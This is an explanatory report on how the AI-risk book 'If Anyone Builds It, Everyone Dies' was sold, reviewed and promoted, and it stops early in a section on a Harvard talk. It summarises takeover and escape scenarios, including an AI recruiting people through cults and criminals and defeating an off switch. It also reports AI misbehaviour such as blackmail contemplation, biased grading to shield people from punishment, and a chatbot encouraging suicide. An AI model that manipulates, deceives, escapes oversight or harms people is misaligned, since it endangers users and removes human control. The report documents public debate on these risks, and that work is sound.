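The British edition came out two days after the American one, and there is no record of it on a British bestseller chart. The British paperback's description at The Nile, an online shop in New Zealand, includes the phrase "instant New York Times bestseller" but doesn't mention any British list. A publisher would normally advertise a high rank in its own country, so the book probably didn't have one in Britain, though it may have sold steadily without reaching a chart. A separate company, NielsenIQ, tracks British book sales.

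Audiobook sales are just as hard to judge. Audible recommended the book in its year-end list, but Audible sells audiobooks and didn't say how many people had listened to this one. The ceiling of 16,600 copies excludes everyone who only listened to the book, which could be a large group, since many people first heard its argument on podcasts.

*The New Yorker* put the book on its list of the best books of the year so far. The publisher's description on Apple Books also mentions *The Guardian*'s best books of 2025 and the Editors' Choice of *Booklist*, a magazine that many American librarians use to decide what to buy. These lists can keep a book visible long after it has left the bestseller charts, and several people may read each library copy. But the lists reflect what editors admired, and many reviewers disagreed with them.

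By March 2026 the book was available in Spanish, Italian and Bulgarian. A Dutch translation, *Als iemand dit bouwt, gaat iedereen dood*, was due on 24 March, and MIRI listed further languages in preparation. The foreign publishers arranged the translations themselves, while MIRI looked for volunteers to help translate the extra material on the book's website. The translations bring the argument to new readers, and a treaty of the kind Yudkowsky and Soares want would need support in many countries. Nobody has yet published sales figures for any of these editions.

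The Nile listed the paperback for release on 17 September 2026, a year after the hardcover. Paperbacks are cheaper and have separate bestseller lists, which gave the book a second chance to reach readers who had missed it or hadn't wanted to pay for a hardcover.

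## How reviewers received the book

Stephen Marche reviewed the book in *The New York Times* on 27 August 2025, almost three weeks before it went on sale, and wrote that it read like a Scientology manual. By the end of October at least a dozen other newspapers and magazines had reviewed it. Reviewers disagreed about whether it was readable. Several took the argument as a serious warning, some enjoyed the book but doubted its conclusion, and others wrote mostly about the authors.

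### The advance endorsements

MIRI had started preparing for this months earlier. The book's title makes many people wonder whether its authors are cranks, and praise from people with reputations to lose quickly reassures them. The institute sent out advance copies and won endorsements from Ben Bernanke, the Nobel-winning economist and former chairman of the Federal Reserve, the geneticist George Church and the computer security expert Bruce Schneier. Former security officials also endorsed the book, including Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Defense Department's AI centre, and Suzanne Spaulding, a former under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security.

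MIRI also hoped to make it easier for others to speak up. One of its employees said some people with existing views on AI found the book compelling but not wholly convincing, and didn't want to say so publicly.

The endorsements are weak evidence that the argument is right. Some of the people MIRI approached never answered, and they may have read the book and disliked it. The same employee said that MIRI had mostly approached people whose support would be useful, without knowing whether they would agree, and had expected several eventual endorsers to disagree strongly. Schneier had written in 2023 that he didn't think AI posed a risk of human extinction, so his praise doesn't necessarily mean that he agreed with the book's title. Bernanke got the book through a supporter's childhood friend, who is an economist's son.

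Few reviewers paid the endorsements much attention. Watkins (2025), in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, a hostile review for the *New Statesman*, mentioned only the actor Stephen Fry and the singer Grimes. *Book Review*, in the AI publication Transformer, noted "glowing testimonials" without naming anyone. Marcus, in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, quoted the physicist Max Tegmark calling the book the most important of the decade. He contrasted this praise with the Scientology comparison and concluded that the truth was somewhere in between.

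The endorsements may have mattered more to shoppers and busy officials than to critics, who are supposed to make up their own minds. The endorsements didn't remove everyone's doubts about the title. Williams (2026), writing in *Book review* in November, still called it hyperbolic and said the book hadn't been on his list of AI books to read.

### Reviewers who took the warning seriously

David Shariatmadari, who edits nonfiction reviews at *The Guardian*, found the book "as clear as its conclusions are hard to swallow". He summarized its main argument, including the claim that nobody can predict how a superintelligence would defeat humanity, only that it would. He thought there was still time to avert disaster and that anyone who cares about the future should read the arguments, but he stopped short of saying that Yudkowsky and Soares are right.

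Tom Whipple, the science editor of *The Times*, considered the book's claims credible, could see no way to avoid the outcome it describes, and hoped the claims were wrong. He also thought parts of the book read like a thriller. In the *San Francisco Chronicle*, Kevin Canfield found the arguments powerful and recommended the book.

Paul Wood's *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence*, in The Spectator, combines a review with an interview with Soares. Wood explained the book's reasoning in more detail and let two sceptics answer it. He covered most of the main steps, including the claim that a machine could do a thousand years of human thinking in a month.

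Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, told Wood that the Sable story was "crap". He said that AI has no goals of its own, and that robots can do so little that anyone chased by a killer robot could just shut the door. The point about robots does little to weaken the story, because Sable gets people to do its early work by starting cults, funding criminals and manipulating a gambler. The point about goals is more serious, because the book's whole argument depends on AI systems at least behaving as though they have goals.

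Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, put the chance of AI killing everyone at 2% or higher. He supported safety testing and international bodies with the power to pause AI development, but thought a pause was not politically possible now. He also wanted to weigh the risk against the diseases that AI might help cure.

Wood concluded that people should err on the side of caution if there is even the slimmest chance of losing all life on Earth. He reached much the same policy as Yudkowsky and Soares without needing to believe their main claim, that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. If they are right, its medical benefits hardly matter, because nobody would live to enjoy them, but if the chance is 2%, the benefits matter a great deal. Wood didn't explain why they shouldn't change the decision in that case.

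*Booklist*, the librarians' magazine, gave the book a starred review and called it a "fire alarm" that deserved serious thought whatever readers made of its conclusions. *Publishers Weekly* also thought the warning deserved attention, but found some of the parables weak and noted that Yudkowsky and Soares gave very little space to opposing views.

### Reviewers who liked it but weren't convinced

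Steven Levy wrote in *Wired* that his gut told him the scenarios were "too bizarre to be true", but that he couldn't be sure, partly because of a study in which an AI model contemplated blackmail. He thought the book's remedies were even less likely than extinction. That may be right, but the danger could be real even if a treaty is politically hopeless. His gut feeling doesn't answer the book's argument either, though he was open about relying on it.

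Ian Leslie, in *The Observer*, praised the book's "clarity, verve, and barely suppressed glee" and found it a lot of fun for a book about human extinction. He doubted that superintelligence was imminent and that it would probably destroy humanity if it came. The title gives no date, so only the second doubt contradicts it, but the first affects how urgent the book's proposed treaty is.

Gary Marcus reviewed the book for *The Times Literary Supplement*. He called Yudkowsky and Soares thoughtful and entertaining, but their book "deeply flawed". He thought the situation was worrying, but not nearly as worrying as they suggested. He had similarly criticised AI 2027 as overconfident while taking the danger seriously. In his newsletter, Marcus advised readers neither to panic nor to dismiss the argument. Two subscribers complained that part of the post was behind a paywall.

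### Reviewers who disputed the evidence

Jacob Aron's review in *New Scientist* had the headline "No, AI isn't going to kill us all, despite what this new book says". He found the book extremely readable and the argument compelling but fatally flawed, and thought people would do better to work on "problems of science fact" such as climate change. This advice only follows if his objection to the argument succeeds, because it depends on how likely the extinction scenario is.

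Adam Becker was harsher in *The Atlantic*. He accepted that Yudkowsky and Soares were sincere but considered them "just wrong", and said they relied on flat assertions and shaky analogies where they needed scientific evidence. Nobody can run an experiment on a superintelligence, so some of the argument has to rest on analogy. But research on how current systems misbehave is growing, and Transformer's reviewer, who accepted that the danger was real, also complained that Yudkowsky and Soares had used too little of it.

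Becker also argued that people who predict doom serve the same interests as people who promise utopia, because both make AI seem enormously powerful. Russell Johnson, who works in religious studies at the University of Chicago, took up the idea in Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*. He described a Super Bowl commercial in which Amazon's Alexa+ kills the actor Chris Hemsworth in several ways before viewers learn that the ad is for Alexa+. Fear can sell a product, but it is harder to see how AI companies would profit from a treaty that shut down their most ambitious research. A warning that suits someone's business may also still be true.

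James Ball made the most specific objections of the hostile reviewers. In *The end is nigh*, Ball (2025) credited Yudkowsky and Soares with explaining current AI models well, but thought they skipped three steps: how anyone would get from those models to a superintelligence, why safeguards would fail, and why it would kill people. He was right about the first, which friendlier critics also found thin. The book gives whole chapters to the other two, including replies to suggestions that an AI might keep humans as trading partners or pets, though Ball may have found those chapters unconvincing.

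Ball also thought the proposed treaty could start a nuclear war. Yudkowsky and Soares want the major powers to threaten military strikes on any country that continues the forbidden research, and Ball asked whether China would accept an American attack on North Korea. Soares had told Wood in their interview that governments should be prepared to bomb a data centre even in a rogue state with nuclear weapons, because the alternative was death. Readers who doubt that the alternative is death have little reason to accept the risk of war.

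Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* while working at Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say that its work will destroy the world. They complained that people worried about AI had no standard argument for critics to respond to, and chose the book as the closest thing to one. In their title, they accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of telling a story that no evidence could disprove. The book's argument is hard to test because Yudkowsky and Soares expect the decisive failure to come only once a superintelligence exists, but people can check some of their claims earlier, such as that training AI systems for difficult tasks makes them pursue goals.

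### Reviewers who wrote about the authors

Marche's comparison with Scientology became the best-known line from the reviews, and critics with milder opinions repeated it. He wrote that following the book's tangents was like being locked in a room with the most annoying students from college on their first mushroom trip. He also disliked the parables and the QR codes that send readers to extra notes online. These complaints gave newspaper readers a vivid idea of what the book was like to read, but they don't show that its argument is wrong.

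In *The Washington Post*, Grace Byron called the book "less a manual than a polemic" and compared it to a message from two aggrieved patriarchs tired of being ignored. She found its instructions vague and some of its predictions more convincing than others, but she accepted that the authors were experts.

Watkins wrote much more about Yudkowsky's life than about his argument. He described Yudkowsky's childhood, his enormous Harry Potter fan fiction and his admirers in Silicon Valley, and quoted what Yudkowsky wrote when his brother died at 19. Watkins believed that Yudkowsky had always been writing about death, first hoping that superintelligence would abolish it and later fearing that it would cause it. He compared Yudkowsky at length with the philosopher Simone Weil, who accepted death and whom Watkins clearly preferred.

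He summarised the book's argument in a few lines, writing that superintelligence will arrive unexpectedly, like one of H. P. Lovecraft's monsters, and wipe people out. He left out the reasons Yudkowsky and Soares give for expecting this, and admitted that he couldn't say whether AI would one day kill everyone. Yudkowsky's biography may explain why he cares so much about the subject, but it isn't evidence that he is mistaken.

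Watkins also thought that Yudkowsky and Soares had cleaned up Yudkowsky's opinions for people who buy books in airports by leaving out any talk of nuclear strikes on data centres. They did keep the threat of bombing data centres, which was what alarmed Ball. Arc reported a better example of something they had played down, from Émile Torres, another very critical reviewer. Yudkowsky and Soares still think that safe superintelligence would be desirable one day, perhaps after people have re-engineered themselves to be more intelligent. That matters to anyone deciding whether to support their treaty, because some potential allies want superintelligence never to exist.

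Kelsey Piper, who knows and likes Yudkowsky, refused to write this kind of review. She wrote in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* that when two people say everyone is about to die, the only question that matters is whether they are right.

### Did British reviewers like it more?

Across newspapers and magazines, British reviews were only slightly more sympathetic than American ones. The difference was larger among newspapers, where *The Guardian* and *The Times* praised the book while *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* were hostile to it.

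| | British publications | American publications |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | *The Guardian*, *The Times* | *San Francisco Chronicle*, *The Spectator*'s World edition |
| Divided | *The Observer*, *The Times Literary Supplement* | *Wired* |
| Hostile | *New Scientist*, *New Statesman*, *The Spectator* | *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post*, *The Atlantic* |

Three of the seven British reviews and three of the six American ones were hostile. *The Spectator* appears on both sides because Wood wrote for its World edition, which is separate from the British magazine that published Ball's attack three weeks later.

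Three of the six newspapers were British and three American, and both hostile newspaper reviews were American. If the two had been distributed at random, both would have been American one time in five. Thirteen reviews are also too few to show any but a very large difference between the countries, and an editor's choice of reviewer may matter more than the country. *The Times Literary Supplement* counts as British here, although Marcus is American.

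### Critics who share the worry

Some of the most thorough criticism came from people who also think that AI might take over the world. Clara Collier reviewed the book for *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. In her review, *More Was Possible*, she wrote that the book barely defends the assumption on which much of its case depends.

That assumption is a fast takeoff, in which AI goes quickly from below human ability to far above it at most mental tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares say that humanity gets only one try at aligning a superintelligence. Collier replied that this is only so hopeless if earlier systems are too different to learn from. If progress is continuous, researchers can learn something from each model about the next. She pointed out that even AI 2027, which she considered relatively extreme, describes several increasingly dangerous systems and gives people chances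 to catch them. In its slowdown ending, catching Agent-4 in a lie saves humanity. Collier found just two sentences on fast takeoff in the book's introduction.

Yudkowsky answered an earlier version of Collier's review by saying that his arguments didn't depend on a fast takeoff. He has a point, because even slow progress must at some stage produce the first system able to defeat humanity, and if that system did so, nobody could try again. But how well people could prepare for it depends on how closely earlier systems resembled it, and Collier's real disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is about that resemblance.

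Her other main objection was that their conclusions had stayed the same while the technology changed. In 2006, Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would write an AI's code by hand, and he expected its values to change suddenly as it improved itself. Now he and Soares argue that AI will have alien values because engineers grow it through training. Collier thought that if the old argument still holds, the details of training are irrelevant, and that if training does matter, its successes count as well as its failures. The book cites Microsoft's chatbot Sydney, which tried to break up a journalist's marriage, but doesn't mention that companies have since made such open hostility very rare. She agreed that the same fixes might fail on more powerful systems.

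Collier's review annoyed some fellow rationalists, members of the community around LessWrong that tries to reason more carefully. One of them replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (the book's initials), agreeing that details matter but arguing that Scott Alexander and Peter Wildeford had criticised the book's details without losing sight of the larger picture. In the discussion of that reply, Collier conceded that she had made the authors' view of an intelligence explosion sound more extreme than it is, but maintained that their story makes sense only if the first AGI differs radically from the systems before it.

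In The Argument, Piper went through the book's premises one at a time. She accepted that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, and wrote that people planning to contain one are like five-year-olds plotting to steal cookies from their parents. She was less sure that its goals would be fatal to people. She wrote that training often goes wrong, but that every AI model reliably answers that two plus two is four. She finished the book as uncertain as before about whether alignment is more like the hard cases or the easy ones.

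Piper called the book very important and not very good. She also identified two premises that Yudkowsky and Soares hardly defend. One is that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that answers questions well but has no long-term goals. The other is that waiting for clearer warning signs makes no sense. She expected AI companies to build systems that are superintelligent in some ways but not in general. Even so, she wanted governments to forbid them from trying to build superintelligence. She argued that nobody would tolerate a nuclear weapons programme at Microsoft just because the company was probably exaggerating its progress.

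Transformer's reviewer agreed about the danger and criticized the prose even more harshly, calling it "unbearably smug". The reviewer also asked why humans keep monkeys around if a superintelligence would have no reason to keep humans. A commenter replied that people have endangered more than half of all primate species, mostly as a side effect of wanting timber and farmland. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly expect humanity to die as a side effect of a superintelligence pursuing its own goals.

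*I enjoyed most of IABIED*, by another worried critic, recommended the first two parts of the book as the best introduction to the risk for general readers and suggested skipping the last. The critic wasn't persuaded by the thesis but still hoped more people would read the book. Such a recommendation may help an organisation trying to warn the public more than agreement about the details would.

MIRI and its supporters answered such critics at length. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the institute, disagreed with the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog but praised his good faith and admitted to laughing several times. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, also criticised the book, and *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* responded to him. MacAskill then accepted that he had worded a sentence about controlling computing power badly.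 He had some sympathy with the complaint that his criticism hadn't sounded worried enough, and added that an option to slow down AI would be extremely valuable. Most of these exchanges took place on forums that few readers of Marche or Watkins would see.

The reviewer for Changing Lanes' *Book Review*, a newsletter, focused on the argument's structure. For extinction to follow, an AI must develop preferences, those preferences must conflict with human values, the AI must try to eliminate people, it must succeed, and people must be unable to learn from failed attempts. If each step has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. That would still be a terrifying risk, but far from the certainty in the book's title.

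The reviewer thought the first step, that a capable AI would want things, was the weakest. Yudkowsky and Soares spend about ten pages on it, and the reviewer objected that a navigation system can route around a closed road without wanting anything. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that an AI, like their chess program, only has to act as though it wants something. But they would still have to show that general training produces goals that last from one task to the next, and that the system would protect those goals from change.

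By the time the reviewer republished the piece in 2026, a report from Anthropic had weakened this objection. Its researchers asked AI models to grade identical transcripts. The models gave positive grades about 74% of the time when they learned that a negative grade would lead to punishment for a transcript's author, but only 3% of the time when a positive grade would. The reviewer took this as a step towards models having goals, and revised their view of the argument but not of the prose.

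## The book tour on television and podcasts

Interviews, unlike reviews, let Yudkowsky and Soares answer objections immediately, and they talked to hosts who otherwise agree on very little. On publication day, MIRI wrote that it wanted to get people talking about the danger, "Not just policymakers and technical folks, but everyone". It already had a publicity firm but also asked supporters for introductions to anyone they knew at news outlets, popular podcasts or YouTube channels.

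### From launch week to December

Some of the first interviews were for people who already followed AI. In *Get ready for LAUNCH WEEK!!!*, Liron Shapira invited the audience of his podcast *Doom Debates* to a live watch party for his interview with Yudkowsky on 15 September 2025, the day before publication. Yudkowsky also went on *Hard Fork*, where Kokotajlo had discussed AI 2027 that spring, and Reed Albergotti of the news site Semafor interviewed both authors. On publication day, in *Can We Survive AI?*, Sam Harris (2025) asked them why many prominent people in technology remain sceptical, among other things. Two days later, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, released the podcast *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025).

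By then, Soares had also appeared on *War Room*, the show of Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon. On 20 September, MIRI (2025) posted on Bluesky that its authors had been live on CNN, ABC News Live and *War Room* in the previous couple of days.

Soares and Yudkowsky then had longer conversations. Soares went on *The World Unpacked*, a podcast of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank. Yudkowsky went on *The Ezra Klein Show*, a *New York Times* podcast whose listeners are mostly liberal and interested in policy. Soares also appeared on *Clearer Thinking*, a podcast about psychology and reasoning, and talked to the YouTube educator Hank Green and to Yascha Mounk, a political scientist who hosts *The Good Fight*. MIRI also listed an appearance on the political show *Breaking Points* among its favourites, without giving a date.

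| Date in 2025 | Programme or event | Guest | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 September | *Doom Debates* | Yudkowsky | People already worried about AI |
| By 16 September | *Hard Fork* | Yudkowsky | Technology |
| By 16 September | *War Room* | Soares | Populist right |
| 16 September | *Making Sense* with Sam Harris | Both | Science, philosophy and politics |
| 18 September | Future of Life Institute podcast | Soares | People already worried about AI |
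| About 18–20 September | CNN and ABC News Live | One or both | General news |
| About 18–20 September | *War Room* | Both | Populist right |
| 25 September | *The World Unpacked* | Soares | Foreign policy |
| 26 September | Politics and Prose, a Washington bookshop | Soares | People who came to the shop |
| 15 October | *The Ezra Klein Show* | Yudkowsky | Liberal, interested in policy |
| 16 October | *Clearer Thinking* | Soares | Psychology and reasoning |
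| 25 November | *The Good Fight* | Soares | Politics |
| By 3 December | Hank Green's interview | Soares | Science education, younger |

Soares did seven of these alone and Yudkowsky three. MIRI didn't explain the split, though one of its employees had acknowledged in August that some people found Yudkowsky's other writing off-putting.

### Bannon and live television

Before its authors spoke, Bannon recommended the book to his audience, calling it "a must read for every person in this nation" and a landmark that everyone should buy. MIRI chose to post these remarks, so they show how warmly he received his guests but not how hard he questioned them.

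Lack of time was a bigger problem on live television than hostility. On *The World Unpacked*, Soares took about 500 words, or three minutes at an ordinary speaking pace, to give what he called "the very quick gloss" on why a superintelligence would kill everyone. He began by listing three questions people might have: how an AI would get the opportunity, why it would want anything its makers didn't intend, and why those wants would involve killing people. He covered only the second and third.

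A guest on a news channel often has only a few minutes, including the questions. Viewers of CNN or ABC News Live could learn that two researchers expect superintelligence to kill everyone, and perhaps one reason why. They probably didn't hear a reply to the first objection most people think of, that someone would switch the machine off.

### Switching it off

In *Will AI Kill Us All?*, Jon Bateman and Soares (2025) had time to discuss that objection and several others. It was Bateman's first episode since taking over *The World Unpacked*. He called the book one of the most remarkable and important in years but pushed back throughout.

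Bateman first asked what superintelligence is, how it differs from existing AI and how close it is. Soares replied that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had set out to build machines that surpass people at every mental task, not to make chatbots. Bateman pointed out that many people take this for a story the companies tell investors. Soares answered that MIRI was older than many of these companies and had talked to some of the founders before they started them. He also mentioned DeepMind's work on the board game Go and on the structure of proteins. This is good evidence that the companies mean what they say, though it doesn't show that they will succeed.

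Soares said that superintelligence could arrive that year or in ten years, and probably wouldn't take twenty. That gave podcast listeners a more definite answer than the book, which names no year. He compared predicting the date to watching primates evolve. A chimpanzee's brain is very similar to a human's, so an observer would have struggled to tell when one species was about to start building a civilisation. Nobody knows whether AI has a similar threshold, or where it would be.

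To explain why a superintelligence would kill people, Soares compared training an AI to breeding animals, where a breeder can understand the pens and the procedure without understanding the DNA. He argued that an AI could pursue nearly any goal that came out of this process better with more resources, and people are using those resources. He compared the AI to builders putting up a skyscraper, who don't hate the ants living on the site. Bateman added that people have destroyed most wildlife by taking over its habitat rather than by hunting it.

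He then brought up the off switch, saying that early humans had no smarter species watching them, reading their minds and keeping a "finger on the big red button", but an AI would. Soares agreed that this gave people more of a chance, but repeated the book's argument that they would get only one try with a system able to take control. Soares said weaker AI models had already appeared to try to escape in laboratories, but admitted that they might have been playing a role.

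Bateman asked why people couldn't use surveillance and force against an escaped AI, as they do against drug cartels and terrorist groups. Soares conceded that they might recover from some early escapes. Beyond a certain level of ability, though, an AI might be able to design its own biological material, and by then the police could do little. He also doubted that people would be as careful as such plans require. Ten years earlier, others had assured MIRI that no developer would ever connect an advanced AI to the internet, but developers did so as soon as they could.

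That last answer is probably the most persuasive to newcomers, because anyone can see that it's true. But developers were careless with systems that seemed harmless, while Bateman was asking about one that had already started hacking and making money, which would give governments much stronger reasons to act. Whether governments could still win depends on how capable the system was when it escaped, which is close to what Collier and Yudkowsky had disagreed about in the reviews.

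In the first half of the conversation, Bateman and Soares covered nearly every main step in the book's argument. They also discussed whether the United States and China could agree to a freeze, and how Soares had mourned the future he thinks humanity may lose.

The next evening, Soares spoke at a branch of Politics and Prose in Washington. The event's listing, *Nate Soares — If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, said he would talk with Jon Wolfsthal, director of global risk at the Federation of American Scientists. Wolfsthal was not neutral, since he had given the book one of its most emphatic endorsements, but the audience could ask its own questions and have books signed. Jim Rutt, who interviewed Soares for 97 minutes on his own podcast, was not neutral either, since he had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk.

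### Klein and Yudkowsky

Klein asked Yudkowsky what he sees that most people don't, what makes him so certain, and why he thinks he hasn't persuaded more people. Yudkowsky also made an argument in this conversation that answers Bateman's doubt about the companies' ambitions. holo.mg's *Early AI Doomer Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Still Sounding the Alarm* (2025) quotes him as saying that companies weren't investing $500 billion in data centres to sell people $20 monthly subscriptions, but to sell employers $2,000 monthly ones. An employer would pay that for a system that can replace a worker, so a listener who has never thought about superintelligence can see why companies might try to build something close to it.

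Another of Yudkowsky's examples went less well. He mentioned a boy whose chatbot had encouraged him to kill himself, to make the point that nobody had programmed the chatbot to do this. The case clearly illustrates why training can produce behaviour that a company doesn't want. But one listener noticed that Yudkowsky hadn't said the boy had died, and thought most people would have said so before using the case as evidence for an abstract claim.

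Many commenters on the video said that Yudkowsky was hard to follow, answered too technically or relied on metaphors, and that Klein hadn't really understood him. Commenters aren't a fair sample of an audience. Still, some people who were trying to follow Yudkowsky's argument couldn't, even though he had been making it for two decades and had far more time than a news channel gives its guests.

The interview also reached people who came to hear someone disagree with it. In *The Case Against Superintelligence*, an episode of his podcast *Deep Questions*, the computer scientist Cal Newport played clips of the interview and replied to Yudkowsky's main points one by one. He addressed listeners who were worried about AI taking over the world or who shared his frustration with "fast and loose prophecies of the apocalypse". Some of them may know Yudkowsky only from the clips Newport chose to rebut.

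### "Would" or "could"

Other hosts besides Klein questioned how certain the authors were. On KERA, a public radio station in Dallas, Krys Boyd opened by remarking on the book's subtitle, *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, which uses "would" rather than "could". The notes for the *Clearer Thinking* episode include the question of whether extinction is "a realistic prediction or a worst-case thought experiment". Mounk began by joking about how cheery the title was and asking Soares what he meant by it.

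Soares told Mounk that if anyone builds artificial superintelligence, "the most likely outcome" is that everybody on the planet dies. The book's own summary says that everyone will die. "Most likely" could mean 60% or 99%, so the two statements don't contradict each other, but a listener could accept the first and reject the second. Mounk titled the episode *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, which weakened the claim further by replacing the "would" in the book's subtitle with "could".

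The weaker wording probably helped on air. Several reviewers had attacked the claim of near-certainty in print, and a host could spend a whole interview doing the same. The case for stopping AI development doesn't need that claim, as Wood had argued. The change in wording also means that many people who heard Soares and agreed were agreeing with a weaker claim than the one in the book's title.

### Green and his critics on the left

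Green's viewers are mostly younger than Klein's, and many of them follow him to learn about science. The most detailed account of his hour-long conversation with Soares is a hostile one, fromjason.xyz's *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (2025), which accuses Green of "outright gushing" and of lacking any critical lens.

Yet the same essay's author also complains that Green "kept asking questions that Nate didn't seem to like", and thought Green kept looking for ordinary explanations while Soares steered him towards exotic ones. That sounds more like a friendly host pressing his guest than an advertisement. The author isn't always reliable, though. The essay says that the 2023 statement on extinction isn't the document that Nobel winners signed, but Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis, who both won Nobel Prizes in 2024, signed it.

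The essay's larger complaint was political. Its author believes that stories about extinction distract people from the harm AI already does, such as its environmental costs and its use against marginalised people, and that they help large companies win licensing rules that would shut out open-source competitors. The author was angrier about a second video, *We've Lost Control of AI*, which Green presented for the science channel *SciShow*. Control AI, a group that campaigns on the risks of superintelligence, paid for it. Green read out the 2023 statement but left out the word "extinction". Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares was his guest in that video, so its audience doesn't count towards their tour.

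This complaint is right that sponsorship is a fair reason to be wary of the *SciShow* video, but sponsorship doesn't show whether Soares was right in the earlier one. The licensing argument also doesn't fit Soares well, because he wants a ban, not licences.

When the news outlet Under the Desk News featured Soares, a commenter repeated the charge that the book distracts from present harms, called him "a terrible guy to platform" and linked to the essay. Some on the left were still willing to host him, including the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff, who talked to him on the Team Human podcast episode *Will AI Kill Us for the Lulz?* But he also faced a suspicion on the left that people warning about AI were serving somebody else's interests, and Bannon's praise could only make that worse.

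### Endorsements and mentions

MIRI told donors that public figures "from Whoopi Goldberg to Matt Yglesias to Steve Bannon" had endorsed the book. Goldberg is an actor and a host of the daytime talk show *The View*, and Yglesias is a centre-left political writer. MIRI's *Media Kit* lists official endorsements from people who supplied a quotation for publicity, and none of the three is among them.

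Bannon endorsed the book, telling his audience to get it and read it. MIRI posted on 15 October that Goldberg had recommended the book on *The View*, but it didn't quote her, and it didn't quote Yglesias in the appeal either. The director Kathryn Bigelow told *The Guardian* that she was reading the book, and MIRI passed this on to its followers. Her comment is more clearly just a mention, since people read books they disagree with, and MIRI rightly left her out of the list it gave donors.

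Even the official endorsements support quite different claims.

| Endorser | What the endorsement commits them to |
|---|---|
| Jon Wolfsthal, former adviser to the president on national security | The book makes a compelling case that superhuman AI would almost certainly annihilate humanity |
| Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum | It is worth reading to understand why many people consider superintelligence uniquely risky |
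| Suzanne Spaulding, former homeland security official | The issue demands attention, whether or not readers agree with the predictions |
| Jack Shanahan, retired general | He doubts that AI is heading towards human extinction, but the proposals deserve serious consideration |

Shanahan's statement may be the most useful to MIRI, although he disagrees with the title. A politician who thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are probably wrong can still follow Shanahan's reasoning that his doubts might be a failure of imagination and that precautions make sense anyway. Bannon's and Goldberg's support shows that the subject isn't yet partisan, but not that their audiences would support the same law. Neither of the Bannon remarks that MIRI quoted mentions a treaty.

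MIRI thinks this range matters because people are more open to hearing about the problem from sources they already trust. MIRI bases this view on conversations with friends and strangers, so it is plausible but not established.

### "Millions of views"

The same appeal for donations describes the audience as millions of people near the top and as millions of views further down. Millions of views is easier to reach, because it includes repeat viewings by the same person. MIRI listed five favourite programmes but gave no count for any of them, so readers cannot check its total by adding them up.

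The claim of "millions" requires at least two million. Patel's interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander had 333,200 YouTube views by mid-2026, and six interviews that popular would total about two million. Yudkowsky and Soares made more than twelve appearances, several with hosts better known to the general public than Patel. It is therefore quite believable that they had two million views by December, but less certain that they reached two million separate people.

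Bannon's *War Room* might have been enough on its own to bring the book to a wide audience. The Daily Signal podcast episode *‘Rebels, Rogues, and Outlaws’* credits the show with "millions of daily viewers". But the episode gives no source for the number and promotes a pictorial history of the show by a man who worked on it, so the number is a poor basis for any estimate.

MIRI's total can't include the 80,000 Hours film about the book, because the film came out three months after the appeal. Public view counts also leave out people who watched CNN or ABC live on television, so the true audience may have been larger than any sum of those counts.

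### The second year

The appeal ended with just over $1.8 million in donations and all the matching funds on offer, far short of its $6 million target. For 2026, MIRI planned to produce less new material and to help other people warn their own audiences. It also wanted more spokespeople, and more free time for those who were already effective.

Soares was still giving interviews a year after the launch. The book had been the news in 2025, but it now served as his credential for explaining events that listeners had already heard about. On 4 September 2026 he was the guest on the daily news podcast of Crooked Media, a liberal company founded by former aides to President Obama. Crooked Media's *Why The Tech World Is Spooked About AI* (2026) covers recent AI hacks, the wider debate about AI, and what Vice President Vance had said about the end times on another podcast. The show notes linked to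 the book and gave the phone number of Congress directly below.

Eleven days later, Soares (2026) published *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* in Zeteo, the left-leaning news company of the broadcaster Mehdi Hasan. Zeteo's introduction misstated the book's title as "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Will Die". Soares repeated that extinction was the most likely outcome. He also wrote that a weaker view, that rushing to build superintelligence carries at least a 10% chance of extinction, had "gone mainstream" among AI researchers. Hasan mentioned in his introduction that several researchers and executives had voiced such fears within the past week.

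The 10% version requires a reader to accept much less than the book does. Someone who thinks humanity will probably survive can still find a one in ten chance of extinction intolerable, which puts Soares on the same side as people like Shanahan. He could now also cite employees who had left their companies in alarm. A year earlier, he had needed to persuade Bateman's listeners that the companies were serious at all.

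Hasan published the essay as one of a pair. The other, due the next day, was by Paris Marx, a Canadian technology critic who hosts the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us* and is sceptical of warnings about the end of humanity. Paying readers could compare two complete cases, though neither writer had to answer the other's questions as Soares had answered Bateman's. Readers who didn't pay Zeteo could see only the opening of the essay, which breaks off as Soares asks why companies that are so worried don't stop.

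## Who the audiences were and how long they paid attention

Nobody seems to have published a survey that asks the general public whether they have heard of AI 2027 or the book. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) covers 2,000 American adults who answered between 29 September and 5 October, about two weeks after the book came out, but it is about advanced AI in general. The one survey tied to either work covers 89 people who went to hear Soares speak at Harvard University in March 2026. The only other clues to who these audiences were are viewing times, national polls and a few remarks by the people who made the videos and podcasts.

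### The people at one talk

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the audience's answers to the same questions before and after the event. Soares, who was helping to measure the effect of his own talk, spoke for 13 minutes. He then discussed the book for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised objections to it, and took questions.

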